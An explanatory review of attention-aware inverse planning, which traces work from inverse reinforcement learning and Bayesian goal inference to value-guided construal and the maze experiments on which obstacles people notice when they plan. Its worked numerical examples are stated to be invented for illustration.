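# Attention-Aware Inverse Planning: Estimating What People Attend To from What They Do

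## What does it mean to infer goals and attention from actions?

Attention-aware inverse planning is a method for using people's actions to estimate which kinds of things they tend to notice or overlook. It is one of several techniques in machine learning and cognitive science for inferring mental states from behaviour. Researchers have mostly used these techniques to infer what people want. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, from New York University and the Toyota Research Institute, instead asked what people take into account. They named and formalised this problem in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

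A driver who goes straight across an icy patch, despite having room to steer around it, may be late and willing to risk a skid, or may not have noticed the ice. The two cases look the same to an observer, but a warning would help only the driver who hadn't noticed the ice, since the other already knows about it. To judge which explanation is more likely, the observer needs a model of how each kind of driver would behave and a rule for inferring the driver's goals and attention from the observed action.

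### Decisions in symbols

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which describes a task as a series of steps where the next situation depends only on the current one and what the person does in it. The *state* $s$ is everything relevant about the current situation, including the car's position and speed and the locations of ice and traffic cones. An *action* $a$ is something the driver can do there, such as keeping straight or steering left. The *transition function* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the action leads to a next state $s'$. Keeping straight moves the car forward on dry road, but on ice the car may also slide sideways. The *reward function* $R(s, a)$ expresses what the driver wants as a number, with points for arriving and penalties for collisions or lost time. The *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$,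 a reward ten steps away keeps about a third of its weight.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* at a state is the total discounted reward that somebody who follows it from there can expect:

$$V(s,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s',\pi)\Big]$$

The value of a state is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the person might take and the states those actions might lead to. An optimal policy has the highest possible value at every state.

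Real people do not always pick the best action, so modellers usually add some noise. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the part of the equation in square brackets, the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy afterwards. The *softmax* rule turns these values into choice probabilities:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is random, and at high values the best action almost always wins. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the driver can either cross the ice or go round it. A driver who has not noticed the ice is planning for a dry road, where going straight is plainly quicker. If that makes crossing worth 2.2 points more than the detour, the rule gives a 0.9 chance of crossing. A hurried driver who has seen the ice sets the possible skid against the time saved. If crossing comes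 out 0.85 points worse, the chance is 0.3. (The point values are invented for illustration.)

### Working backwards to a goal

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates the reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the problem for optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021), in a survey of the field, give the example of cars merging from a motorway entry ramp, whose recorded trajectories could show how a typical driver balances safety and speed.

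Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, if every state has zero reward, every policy is optimal, so any route a driver takes is consistent with the driver having no preferences. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it by preferring reward functions that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as which lane a car is in and whether it has just hit another car. Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is negligible. They proved that this yields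 a policy that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own reward, but acknowledged that the algorithm is not guaranteed to recover that reward's weights.

The gap matters for attention. In one of their experiments, an author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. One style was to stay in the middle lane and ignore all other cars, crashing into any in the way. The learned weight on collisions for that style was 0.0094, close to zero, compared with −0.0767 for a careful style and 0.2340 for a style that aimed at other cars. The near-zero weight doesn't show that the middle-lane driver did not mind crashing, because a driver who dreaded crashes but could not see the other cars might have driven in exactly the same way.

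Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that could handle imperfect demonstrations. In its simplest form, their model gives each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This softmax over whole routes differs from a softmax over single actions. For example, if three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them start along the same stretch, choosing among whole routes gives each a probability of one third, while choosing step by step gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each.

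They fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the predicted route matched the real one for about 79% of the distance, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. So it seems a decent approximation to assume that people who drive around a city for a living act roughly in line with some reward.

### How people read each other

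Ordinary people also infer goals from actions, without any training. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that they use a similar calculation. On this account, an observer expects other people to pursue their goals efficiently, and favours whichever goal would have made the observed movements likely. The formal model uses the softmax rule above, but unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it is meant to predict what an observer would conclude about the actor, whether or not the observer is right.

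In their first experiment, 16 participants watched dots move through small mazes. The instructions described the dots as aliens heading for one of three marked goals, and participants rated how likely each goal was at various points along the way. Some mazes had a wall with a gap in it. An alien heading for the goal beyond the gap would have taken this short cut, so when an alien went round the wall instead, participants rated that goal less likely, well before the alien had turned towards any goal.

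A model in which goals may occasionally change correlated with the ratings at 0.97, but a crude rule that uses only the latest move reached 0.96, so these correlations barely distinguish the two. The better evidence comes from the trials in which the latest move was ambiguous and the earlier path was not. In those trials, participants relied on the earlier path, which the model predicts and the crude rule cannot.

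*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea but replaces the dot with a jointed body that stacks blocks and crosses obstacle courses. In its model, the probability of a plan falls exponentially with the energy needed to carry it out. The model's predictions closely track human judgments.

### The assumption of near-optimal behaviour

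Both lines of work usually assume that people act nearly optimally, given the world as it really is. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour, Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the expert is trying to do well, and Ziebart and colleagues allowed for noise. In all of these, the modeller still computes plans using the true layout of the task. Baker and colleagues explicitly limited their model to the special case in which the actor has complete perceptual access to the environment, so that beliefs equal the facts, and left the general case to later work.

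Banerjee and colleagues grant that there are good reasons for the assumption. Although it is false as a description of human psychology, it supports algorithms that scale to large problems and make predictions in new situations, and for a long time no comparably general account of human error existed.

Adding noise does not fix the problem. Lowering $\beta$ makes a driver erratic everywhere, at cones and junctions as much as on ice, but a driver who overlooks ice makes a specific mistake only where there is ice and may drive without fault elsewhere.

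### Two explanations and one driver

Bayes' rule supplies the reverse step. The probability of an explanation after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the observation was if the explanation is true:

$$P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{explanation}) \times P(\text{explanation})$$

Suppose the observer initially considers the two explanations for the icy crossing equally likely and uses the crossing probabilities from earlier, 0.3 for the hurried driver and 0.9 for the one who did not notice. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.15 and 0.45. Dividing these by their sum, 0.60, gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Oversight is therefore the more likely explanation, but an observer who concluded this would be wrong one time in four.

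Further on, the same driver slows down for a clearly visible cone. Suppose a driver in a hurry would do that with probability 0.2, and a driver who had merely failed to notice the ice would do it with probability 0.9. The observer repeats the calculation, now starting from 0.25 and 0.75.

| Explanation | At the start | Chance of crossing the ice | After the crossing | Chance of slowing for the cone | After the slowing |
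|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry, saw the ice | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.07 |
| Did not notice the ice | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.93 |

The cone shifted the odds more than the ice did because the two explanations differ more in how likely they make slowing for a cone. Adding a different kind of observation can help when repeating the same one would not change the odds. If a driver is so late that they would cross the ice with probability 0.9 even after seeing it, crossing is equally likely under both explanations, and an observer who starts at even odds would still be at even odds after watching a hundred crossings. A single cone, with the same probabilities of slowing as before, would raise the probability that the driver didn't notice the ice from 0.5 to about 0.82. This is a question of *identifiability*, which means whether the data could, even in principle, distinguish one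 value of an unknown from another.

Baker and colleagues found that human observers are sensitive to this. A person who makes a detour on the way home might be wandering or running an errand. If they pass through the same spot when they set out from somewhere else, the errand becomes much more plausible. In the third of their experiments, 23 participants watched an alien travel to its goal by up to four paths from varying starting points, then judged which of two routes it would take from a new start. Participants came increasingly to expect a detour when the paths kept bending through one midpoint for no reason that the layout could explain, but not when the paths had no midpoint in common. A model that allowed for one intermediate goal correlated with these judgments at 0.96, compared with −0.03 for a model with only a single fixed goal. The same logic applies to telling a goal from a blind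 spot, although these participants were only telling one goal from another.

One weakness of the driver calculation is that it considers only the explanations on its list. Slowing for the cone is evidence against hurry, but a calm driver who saw the ice and thought it harmless would also cross it and slow for the cone. If that driver were on the list, the 0.93 would have to be split between that explanation and the driver having missed the ice. The calculation also assumes that one explanation covers both moments, but a driver might miss the ice and then, a minute later, remember an appointment and start to hurry.

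### What "cognitive bias" covers here

Banerjee and colleagues use the term "cognitive bias" in their title, but they estimate only attentional bias, a standing tendency to include or leave out a kind of object more than its usefulness for the plan explains. Most people know the term from the psychology of judgment, where it also covers errors such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Banerjee and colleagues leave other kinds of human error, and the limits of perception, to future work.

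So a driver who misses one icy patch has not shown a bias, since anybody can miss one patch. Ignoring a car parked well out of the way does not show a bias either, because that car does not affect the route. Banerjee and colleagues use a theory called value-guided construal to determine what a sensible driver would leave out. In this theory, people choose a simplified version of the scene by weighing how well the resulting plan works against how much they must represent. The bias is any remaining departure from the choice the theory predicts.

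They also assume that the reward function is known. On the icy road, their observer would already know how much the driver cares about lost time and collisions, and would estimate only the driver's tendency to overlook ice. Working out whether the driver was in a hurry or missed the ice is therefore a broader problem than the one they formalised. By 2023, cognitive scientists had begun to study how to infer wants and attention together. Inverse reinforcement learning normally makes the opposite simplification. It assumes the person has seen everything and estimates what they want, and this estimate can be badly wrong when they have missed something.

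## How do people choose which parts of a scene to plan with?

Banerjee and colleagues use value-guided construal to judge what a driver can sensibly leave out when planning. The idea comes from *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2022). Ho and colleagues expressed this judgement as a formula and tested it on people solving mazes.

Older theories of planning mostly start from a complete picture of the task. In Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 account, a chess player has the whole board, all the pieces and the rules in mind, and searches through sequences of moves. The player saves effort by looking only a few moves ahead or examining only promising moves. Ho and colleagues propose that people also simplify their picture of the task. In a lecture on this work, *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial*, Ho points to a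 1966 chess study in which an expert's gaze moved among a few interacting pieces and skipped the rest of the board.

### Planning in one world and acting in another

A *construal* is the simplified version of a situation that a person plans with. Ho and colleagues build it from cause-and-effect relationships, such as that pulling on a coffee table moves it and that walking into a couch stops you. Someone whose construal includes only the table might plan to walk backwards while pulling it across the living room, and could then trip over the couch.

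In symbols, each relationship $\phi_i$ assigns a probability to every possible next state, and a construal $C$ that includes $k$ of them multiplies their probabilities together:

$$P_C(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{\phi_1(s' \mid s,a) \times \cdots \times \phi_k(s' \mid s,a)}{Z}$$

The divisor $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

In a maze, one relationship covers ordinary movement. Pressing an arrow key moves the dot one square with a probability very close to 1 and leaves it in place with a probability of 0.00001. Each wall adds a relationship that rules out entering its squares. If a wall blocks the move, multiplying the two relationships leaves staying put as the only possible outcome, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. If the construal omits the wall, the person imagines the dot moving through it.

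Banerjee and colleagues use a simpler version in which a construal is a subset of the objects in the scene. They take a policy that is optimal for the full task and hide from it every object outside the subset. They consider this roughly equivalent to the original version.

The theory has two nested steps. The inner loop takes one construal and computes the best plan for the simplified task. The outer loop compares construals by how well their plans would do in the real task, and subtracts a cost for complexity. The result is the *value of representation*:

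$$\text{VOR}(C) = V(s_0, \pi_C) - |C|$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the plan computed with construal $C$, and $V(s_0,\pi_C)$ is the expected total reward from following that plan from the starting state $s_0$ under the real transition function. The last term, $|C|$, is the number of objects in the construal. Ho and colleagues chose this penalty because it is simple and requires few assumptions about how the mind computes plans, and they note that a richer one could replace it.

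Each object kept in mind subtracts one point, in the same units as the reward, so whether an object is worth noticing depends on how much reward is at stake. In the mazes, each step also subtracts one point, so keeping an obstacle in mind lowers the score as much as walking one extra square. Leaving out an obstacle that blocks the route usually lowers the score far more, because the plan is a fixed rule and anyone following it would keep pressing the same key against the wall. With the discount rate of 0.99 that Ho and colleagues used, being stuck forever has a value of −100, while a 15-step route has a value of about −14.

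People don't always find the best construal, so the model uses a softmax here too:

$$P(C) = \frac{e^{\text{VOR}(C)/\alpha}}{\sum_{C'} e^{\text{VOR}(C')/\alpha}}$$

The *temperature* $\alpha$ is the inverse of the earlier $\beta$, so a person with a lower temperature picks the best construal more reliably. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions before collecting data, with the temperature fixed at 0.1. They calculated the probability that a person attends to an object by adding up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

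### The overtaking driver

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the theory with a driver who wants to overtake the car ahead on a highway, with another car in the passing lane and a third parked at the side of the road. Their example includes no numbers, so the values below are invented.

Suppose a driver who thinks only about the car ahead makes a plan worth 40 points on the real road. The driver expects it to score much higher because they imagine an empty passing lane, but it sometimes ends in a crash. If the driver also considers the car in the passing lane, they make a plan worth 90. Considering the parked car as well leaves the value at 90, because the best way to overtake is the same whether or not that car is there.

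| Objects in the construal | Real worth of the plan | Cost | Value of representation | Chance at temperature 1 | Chance at temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 40 | 1 | 39 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Car ahead, car in passing lane | 90 | 2 | 88 | 73% | over 99.99% |
| Car ahead, car in passing lane, parked car | 90 | 3 | 87 | 27% | about 0.005% |

The best construal contains the two moving cars. At a temperature of 1, the driver also attends to the parked car about 27% of the time, because including it lowers the score by only one point. At 0.1, the same difference counts ten times as much, and the driver attends to the parked car about once in 22,000 times. Banerjee and colleagues in effect use a temperature of 1 and add a term for bias to the score. Choices at that temperature are random enough that a single glance at a parked car is weak evidence of a driver's habits.

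Under the formula, it can also be sensible to leave out an object when doing so slightly worsens the expected result. Suppose the car in the passing lane is so far back that keeping it in mind improves the expected result by only half a point. That is less than the one point the formula subtracts for keeping it in mind, so the best construal now leaves it out. At a temperature of 1, the driver would attend to the car about 38% of the time. A driver who overlooked it would run a small risk but would not have an attentional bias as Banerjee and colleagues use the term.

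In a post for general readers, also titled *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, one of the team explained relevance by asking which obstacles in a maze would change the best route if removed. This works as a rule of thumb, but it fails when two obstacles block the same short cut. Removing only one doesn't change the best route, yet a person who forgot both would walk into a dead end. The formula handles this case correctly. The best construal includes just one of the two, and either will do, so the model gives each about an even chance of attention.

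### Did people notice the obstacles that mattered?

Ho and colleagues needed a task in which people could see everything but still had a reason to ignore some of it, so they used mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had the same black cross of walls in the middle and seven blue obstacles that differed from maze to maze. Participants moved a dot to a goal with the arrow keys. A green square on the goal shrank unless they kept moving, and they earned a 10-cent bonus if they arrived before it vanished.

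In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues analysed data from 161 people recruited online, each of whom solved twelve mazes. After each maze, participants saw it again with each of its seven obstacles highlighted in turn, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of that obstacle they had been at any point.

That gives 84 obstacles. The researchers sorted them twice, first by whether the model gave them more than an even chance of being in the construal, and then by whether their average awareness rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The two sortings agreed much more often than expected by chance, with an effect size of 0.52, which is the same as a correlation for two yes-or-no classifications. Yang's *Replication of initial experiment from Mark Ho et al. (2022)*, an informal repeat with 88 people, found the same effect size.

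Awareness ratings alone are weak evidence of what people plan with, because participants could see the obstacles while they moved and may simply have noticed whatever they had to steer around. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared after the first step but still blocked the way, so people had to work out the whole route in advance. On a random half of the trials, the maze also ended after two steps and the ratings began immediately, before participants could learn much from moving. The model still predicted the ratings in both kinds of trial, though the association was somewhat weaker than in the first experiment. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction went with a rise of about 0.11 in awareness, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 in the first experiment.

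### Relevant obstacles far from the path

Another difficulty is that the obstacles that affect a route tend to lie beside it. A person who paid attention to everything near the planned path, without weighing usefulness, would give much the same ratings as one who followed the theory. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues designed four *critical mazes*, each with at least one obstacle that determined the best route but lay far from it. Ho compares this to a truck that blocks a distant bridge. A driver who knows about the truck takes another road because of it, and so never goes near the bridge.

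The critical mazes also allowed a better test of memory. The researchers analysed data from 156 people, half of whom gave awareness ratings as before. The other 78 saw a grid containing only a green obstacle and a yellow one, and had to say which had been in the maze and how confident they were. This question has a right answer, so it doesn't depend on people's ability to describe their own attention. The model predicted both accuracy and confidence. When the predicted probability of attention rose by one standard deviation, the odds of a correct answer nearly doubled.

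Even so, some obstacles may be easier to remember because of their shape or position, whatever the task. Ho and colleagues tested this with new participants who saw the same patterns but, instead of solving a maze, pressed a key when a red dot appeared. Each was paired with someone from the planning experiment, saw the patterns for as long as that person had studied them before moving, and then answered the same questions. If the patterns alone made certain obstacles memorable, this group should have remembered the same ones as the planners.

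Each person in a second control group followed a trail of breadcrumbs placed every two steps along the exact path that one of the original participants had taken. They made the same moves without needing to plan, which controlled for the effects of moving through the maze. For the recall questions, the perception control had 88 participants and the movement control had 80.

The researchers then tested whether the theory explained anything about what the planners remembered beyond what the average answers of both control groups for each obstacle could explain. It did for all three measures. The model's coefficient fell only from 0.65 to 0.58 for accuracy, but from 0.104 to 0.039 for confidence and from 0.175 to 0.054 for awareness ratings. So perception and movement seem to account for more than half of the model's apparent success with confidence and awareness, but for little of its success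 with accuracy. This is a fairly good result for the theory, because accuracy is the most objective of the three measures.

### Uncovering obstacles with a mouse

These experiments measure memory after planning ends. Ho and colleagues also wanted to observe attention while people were still planning, so they hid the obstacles. Participants saw the start, the goal and the central walls, and could uncover one obstacle at a time by holding the mouse over it. They could not uncover any more once they began to move. The researchers recorded which obstacles people looked at and for how long.

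They ran this version with 167 people on the original mazes and 179 on the critical ones. On both sets, people were more likely to uncover the obstacles the model rated as relevant, and kept the mouse on them longer. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction roughly doubled the odds that a person would uncover an obstacle.

Memory can't explain these results, but the design has another weakness, because the model's predictions are calculated from the whole maze, while participants had to find the obstacles first. They couldn't tell that an obstacle was irrelevant before they knew where it was, so some of the uncovering must have been exploration. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, later fitted these data better with a model in which people add objects to their mental representation only as their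 imagined path reaches them.

### Ten rival predictors

People might also plan with the whole maze in mind and remember some obstacles better as a by-product. A person who mentally tries out one route after another will keep running into certain walls, and may remember them for that reason alone. On this view, the pattern of attention results from planning but doesn't make it easier.

Ho and colleagues set out ten alternative predictors of attention. Two counted how often simulated runs of standard search algorithms ran into each obstacle. One measured the distance from an obstacle to the narrow passages that connect different parts of the maze. Another measured how much the obstacle overlapped with the squares a person would cross if there were no blue obstacles. The other six were simpler: the distance to the path the person took, the moment the person came closest to the obstacle, and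 the distances to the start, the goal, the central walls and the middle of the grid. When people had not yet walked a path, or the measure came from the planning stage, they used the distance to the best path instead of the path taken.

For this comparison they used a more flexible version of their own model, in which people can revise the construal as they plan different parts of the route. An obstacle may matter for only the first few moves, and a person can then drop it. If $s$ is the current position and $C$ the current construal, the value of the best sequence of revisions is:

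$$V(s,C) = U(s) + \max_{C'}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, C')\,V(s',C') - |C' \setminus C|\Big]$$

$U(s)$ is the reward at the current position. $P(s' \mid s, C')$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ in the real maze when following the plan for the new construal $C'$. The last term counts only newly added obstacles, so keeping or dropping an obstacle adds no penalty. The model gives each obstacle a score for how long it stays in the construal, while the simpler version gives only the probability that it is included.

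The researchers put all the predictors into one statistical model, then removed them one at a time and used the Akaike information criterion (AIC) to measure how much worse the model became. AIC is higher when a model fits worse or has more predictors. The table shows how much AIC rose when they removed value-guided construal and when they removed the most important rival predictor.

| Measure | Rise without value-guided construal | Most important rival | Rise without that rival |
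|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, first experiment | 499 | Distance to path taken | 1,080 |
| Awareness, route planned in advance, full trials | 280 | Distance to path taken | 508 |
| Awareness, route planned in advance, trials cut short | 204 | Distance to best path | 244 |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | Distance to path taken | 6 |
| Recall confidence, critical mazes | 179 | Distance to middle of grid | 9 |
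| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | Distance to path taken | 72 |
| Uncovering, original mazes | 292 | Distance to best path | 163 |
| Time spent on obstacle, original mazes | 175 | Distance to narrow passages | 113 |
| Uncovering, critical mazes | 181 | Overlap with obstacle-free route | 94 |
| Time spent on obstacle, critical mazes | 249 | Distance to middle of grid | 38 |

Value-guided construal helps predict every measure, and neither search algorithm comes close to replacing it. But distance to the path is a stronger predictor of the awareness ratings on the original mazes, so the first experiment alone would suggest that people mainly notice what lies near their route and that usefulness has a smaller influence. The stronger evidence for the theory comes from the critical mazes, where it adds a good deal to the prediction of recall accuracy and distance to the path adds almost nothing.

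When Ho and colleagues tuned the model's noise settings separately for each measure, it explained 87% of the variation between obstacles in recall accuracy on the critical mazes, but only 30% of the variation in how long people kept the mouse on obstacles in the original mazes. The other measures fell in between. These figures somewhat overstate how well the model matches people, because the researchers chose the settings that fit best. They also describe averages over many participants. A model can predict well which obstacles people generally remember and still predict poorly what one person had in mind, which is what attention-aware inverse planning has to estimate.

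### A standard of comparison

Ho and colleagues generated their predictions with a program that evaluated every possible construal, of which there are 128 in a maze with seven obstacles. For each one, the program computed the best plan in the simplified maze, scored that plan in the real maze, and subtracted a penalty for the attention the construal requires. This procedure works out what an ideal planner with limited attention would do, and Ho and colleagues state that it is not a model of what goes on in people's heads. The experiments test whether people's attention follows the same pattern as the ideal planner's.

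Working through all 128 construals would be harder than planning once with every obstacle included, because a person would have to know the complete maze and plan in it many times. With twenty objects, there would be over a million construals to try. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, scoring a construal exactly takes more computation than planning with the full scene.

Ho and colleagues leave open how people find good construals without such a search. In TheScienceBreaker's *How do people see, simplify, and solve problems?*, a short account of the study, Ho suggests that a person could begin with the simplest construal and add details only as needed. Background knowledge could also help, as when a chess player considers the queen first because she knows it is the strongest piece. Other researchers have looked for the mechanism in vision. In *How attention simplifies mental representations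 for planning*, da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) propose that attention works like a spotlight and also takes in whatever lies close to a relevant object.

How people arrive at a construal matters less for inferring attention from behaviour if the theory predicts roughly the construals they form, because a forward model only has to get the probabilities right. But if people regularly form different construals, an observer who relies on the theory will infer a bias towards or against certain objects, when the real cause may be how people search a scene or how close together the objects are.

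## How do people depart from the best simplification?

Attention-aware inverse planning treats a bias as the gap between a person's construal and the one a sensible planner would choose. This gap is informative only if two conditions hold. People must have attentional tendencies that carry over from one situation to the next, and a person without such tendencies must simplify roughly as value-guided construal predicts. Research since the 2022 maze experiments gives some support to the first condition and casts doubt on the second.

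### Sticking with a construal that used to work

In the 1940s, the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a box of tacks and some matches, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People often miss this because they keep thinking of the box as a container, an error known as functional fixedness. Ho points out in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they all accept the solution once they see it, so they don't lack the knowledge.

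In *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning*, Ho, Cohen and Griffiths (2023) explain such errors by the mental effort of representing details, which value-guided construal already includes, and the mental effort of switching from one representation to another. To separate the two, they built mazes from notched blocks. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) used a similar maze in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* to study how observers misjudge people's goals. Each block in that maze is three squares by three, with solid dark blue squares and light blue notches that a player can walk through. Everyone sees the same picture, but a player who thinks of each block as one solid obstacle will walk around it.

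In two preregistered online studies, of 377 and 294 adults, participants could choose their own way through the mazes. The notches were of little use in the early mazes but offered shortcuts in later ones. People tended to ignore the notches at first, as value-guided construal predicts, but many kept ignoring them when they would have helped. In his lecture, Ho describes twelve training mazes followed by eight test mazes, and reports that the effect of the training condition in the larger study was more than eleven standard errors from zero.

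The researchers modelled each person as holding one of two construals, "only blocks" or "blocks and notches", and carrying it into the next maze unless they switched. A model that penalized both complexity and switching explained people's behaviour best, and the complexity penalty also predicted their reaction times. The flexible version of value-guided construal from 2022 already included a penalty for adding an obstacle partway through a maze. The new switching penalty also applies between mazes, so a person's history affects what they notice.

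Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much this could matter. Suppose a notch saves three steps, worth one point each, and keeping notches in mind subtracts one point. The construal with notches is then better by two points, and at a temperature of 1 a person would choose it 88% of the time. If switching to it subtracts another 2.5 points, it is half a point worse, and the person would choose it 38% of the time. An observer whose model has no switching cost would expect 88% and see 38%. The observer could explain the difference exactly with a bias of 2.5 points against notches.

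This is a bias in a sense, because the person leaves out notches more often than the notches' usefulness explains. An estimate of it would probably predict the person's behavior in the next maze well. But the bias comes from the mazes the person happened to solve beforehand, and the same person might not show it after different training. If a dozen mazes can create such a habit, a few others may remove it, so an estimate made today could predict poorly next week.

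### Attention spreads to nearby objects

Position also affects what people notice. Value-guided construal scores an obstacle by its effect on the plan, so it predicts that an irrelevant obstacle gets no extra attention for being next to a relevant one. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues tested this prediction by reanalysing the first two maze experiments and running a new one in person.

The new experiment had 35 participants and 24 mazes, each shown in four orientations. Every maze had six obstacles, three on each side. Participants studied the maze for six seconds while looking at the centre, then had to move to the goal after the obstacles disappeared. Eye tracking confirmed that they kept their gaze on the centre in most trials, so the results are unlikely to be due to participants looking longer at some obstacles than at others.

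The researchers predicted each awareness rating from the same person's ratings of the other obstacles, ordered by distance. In the first maze experiment, the coefficients were 0.26 and 0.29 for the two nearest obstacles and −0.13 for each of the two farthest. A person who noticed one obstacle was therefore more likely to notice its neighbours and less likely to notice distant ones. The pattern remained after they removed what value-guided construal could explain, and it also appeared in the other two datasets.

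People also came closer to the ideal construal when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze. But in three of the twelve mazes designed to be one-sided, participants on average paid more attention to the wrong side.

To capture the spread, the researchers added a "spotlight" to the theory. They first calculated each obstacle's probability of attention in the usual way, then replaced it with a weighted average over that obstacle and any others within three squares. With equal weights, for example, a relevant obstacle at 0.9 and an irrelevant neighbour at 0.1 would both end up at 0.5. The spotlight can therefore make people notice irrelevant obstacles and overlook relevant ones.

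This version predicted awareness better in all three datasets, by 71 to 203 points on the Bayesian information criterion, which, like AIC, penalises a model for extra complexity. In the new experiment, though, it helped only in mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. In the one-sided mazes, the original theory fitted better by 42 points.

The journal eLife published the study with an assessment by its editors and reviewers, who called the evidence convincing but thought the treatment of attention could be refined. One reviewer suggested that people might mentally trace a route through the maze, with attention spreading along it, which would make a spotlight too simple a description. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that people often noticed obstacles far from the route, which tracing alone cannot explain, but they accepted that people might use both tracing and a spotlight.

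### Lasting differences between people

The spread of attention varied between participants. For each one, the researchers measured how steeply the influence of other obstacles fell with distance. The mean slope was −0.08 (standard deviation 0.04), and some participants showed almost no effect. Those with the steepest slopes also tended to be very aware of a few obstacles and hardly aware of the rest.

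The best evidence for a lasting tendency is that the same people tended to have uneven awareness across different mazes. For each maze, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues measured how lopsided a person's awareness of obstacles was between left and right, whichever side it favoured. People who were lopsided when the relevant obstacles were on the left were usually lopsided when they were on the right too, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between lopsidedness in these one-sided mazes and in balanced ones was 0.88, so some people concentrate on one side even when the task gives them no reason to.

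These correlations are high for a psychological measure, but they give only limited support to inverse planning. They come from ratings within a single experiment, and part of the consistency could reflect how people use a rating scale. Someone who habitually gives the lowest rating to anything they half noticed will look more lopsided in every maze. The tendency also concerns regions of a screen, while Banerjee and colleagues want to estimate tendencies to attend to kinds of object, such as cones or parked cars. A person could have a stable habit of attending to certain regions without having one for kinds of object.

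The researchers also tried giving each person their own spotlight width. They estimated the widths from the one-sided mazes and used them to predict awareness in the balanced ones, so that the model was not fitted to the answers it was meant to predict. The personal widths improved the fit by 1,487 points over a common width. The researchers left out seven of the 35 participants because their ratings did not yield a usable width. They also advise caution because each person completed few trials.

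### Large differences in awareness, small differences in action

Banerjee and colleagues have no awareness ratings, so they have to infer attention from actions, and the actions hardly varied in these 11-by-11 mazes. Participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and within nine moves of the best path. The nine-move limit was three standard deviations above the average, so most people strayed much less.

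In the overtaking example, a driver who thinks about the parked car and one who ignores it overtake in the same way, because the car makes no difference to the best plan. An observer could not detect a tendency to notice such cars from the overtaking alone, however strong it was. A tendency affects what a person does only if it makes them leave out something relevant, or notice something that would otherwise go unnoticed and would change the plan. A good test of attention therefore needs situations in which people who notice different things have reason to act differently.

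How fast people moved reflected their attention to some extent. They solved mazes more quickly when the relevant obstacles were mostly on one side. Surprisingly, they were also faster on trials where their awareness departed further from value-guided construal. The researchers suggest that concentrating on one side may speed people up while also moving them away from the theory's predictions. If so, departing from the supposedly best construal is not always a handicap. A method that uses only people's choices of action would miss this information about speed.

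One reviewer objected that the study relied on people's own reports of awareness. In response, the researchers compared the ratings with the other measures from the 2022 experiments. Awareness ratings correlated at 0.86 with how accurately people remembered obstacles and at 0.76 with the probability that people uncovered them with the mouse. These measures came from different people, so the correlations show that the ratings identify which obstacles people generally notice, but not that one person's ratings accurately record what that person had in mind.

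### Building a construal along the way

Spotlights and switching costs modify value-guided construal but keep its central idea, that people choose a construal by its worth. Chen and colleagues doubt that people make such a choice at all. Scoring a construal exactly takes more work than planning with the full scene, because it requires the full simulation that the construal was meant to avoid. A planner could instead learn from experience which things are usually worth representing, but Chen and colleagues argue that such learning does not carry over easily to new tasks.

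The objection does not refute value-guided construal as an ideal standard. But Ho and colleagues also claim that people do form value-guided construals, and if people cannot make the full comparison, their construals may differ systematically from the standard.

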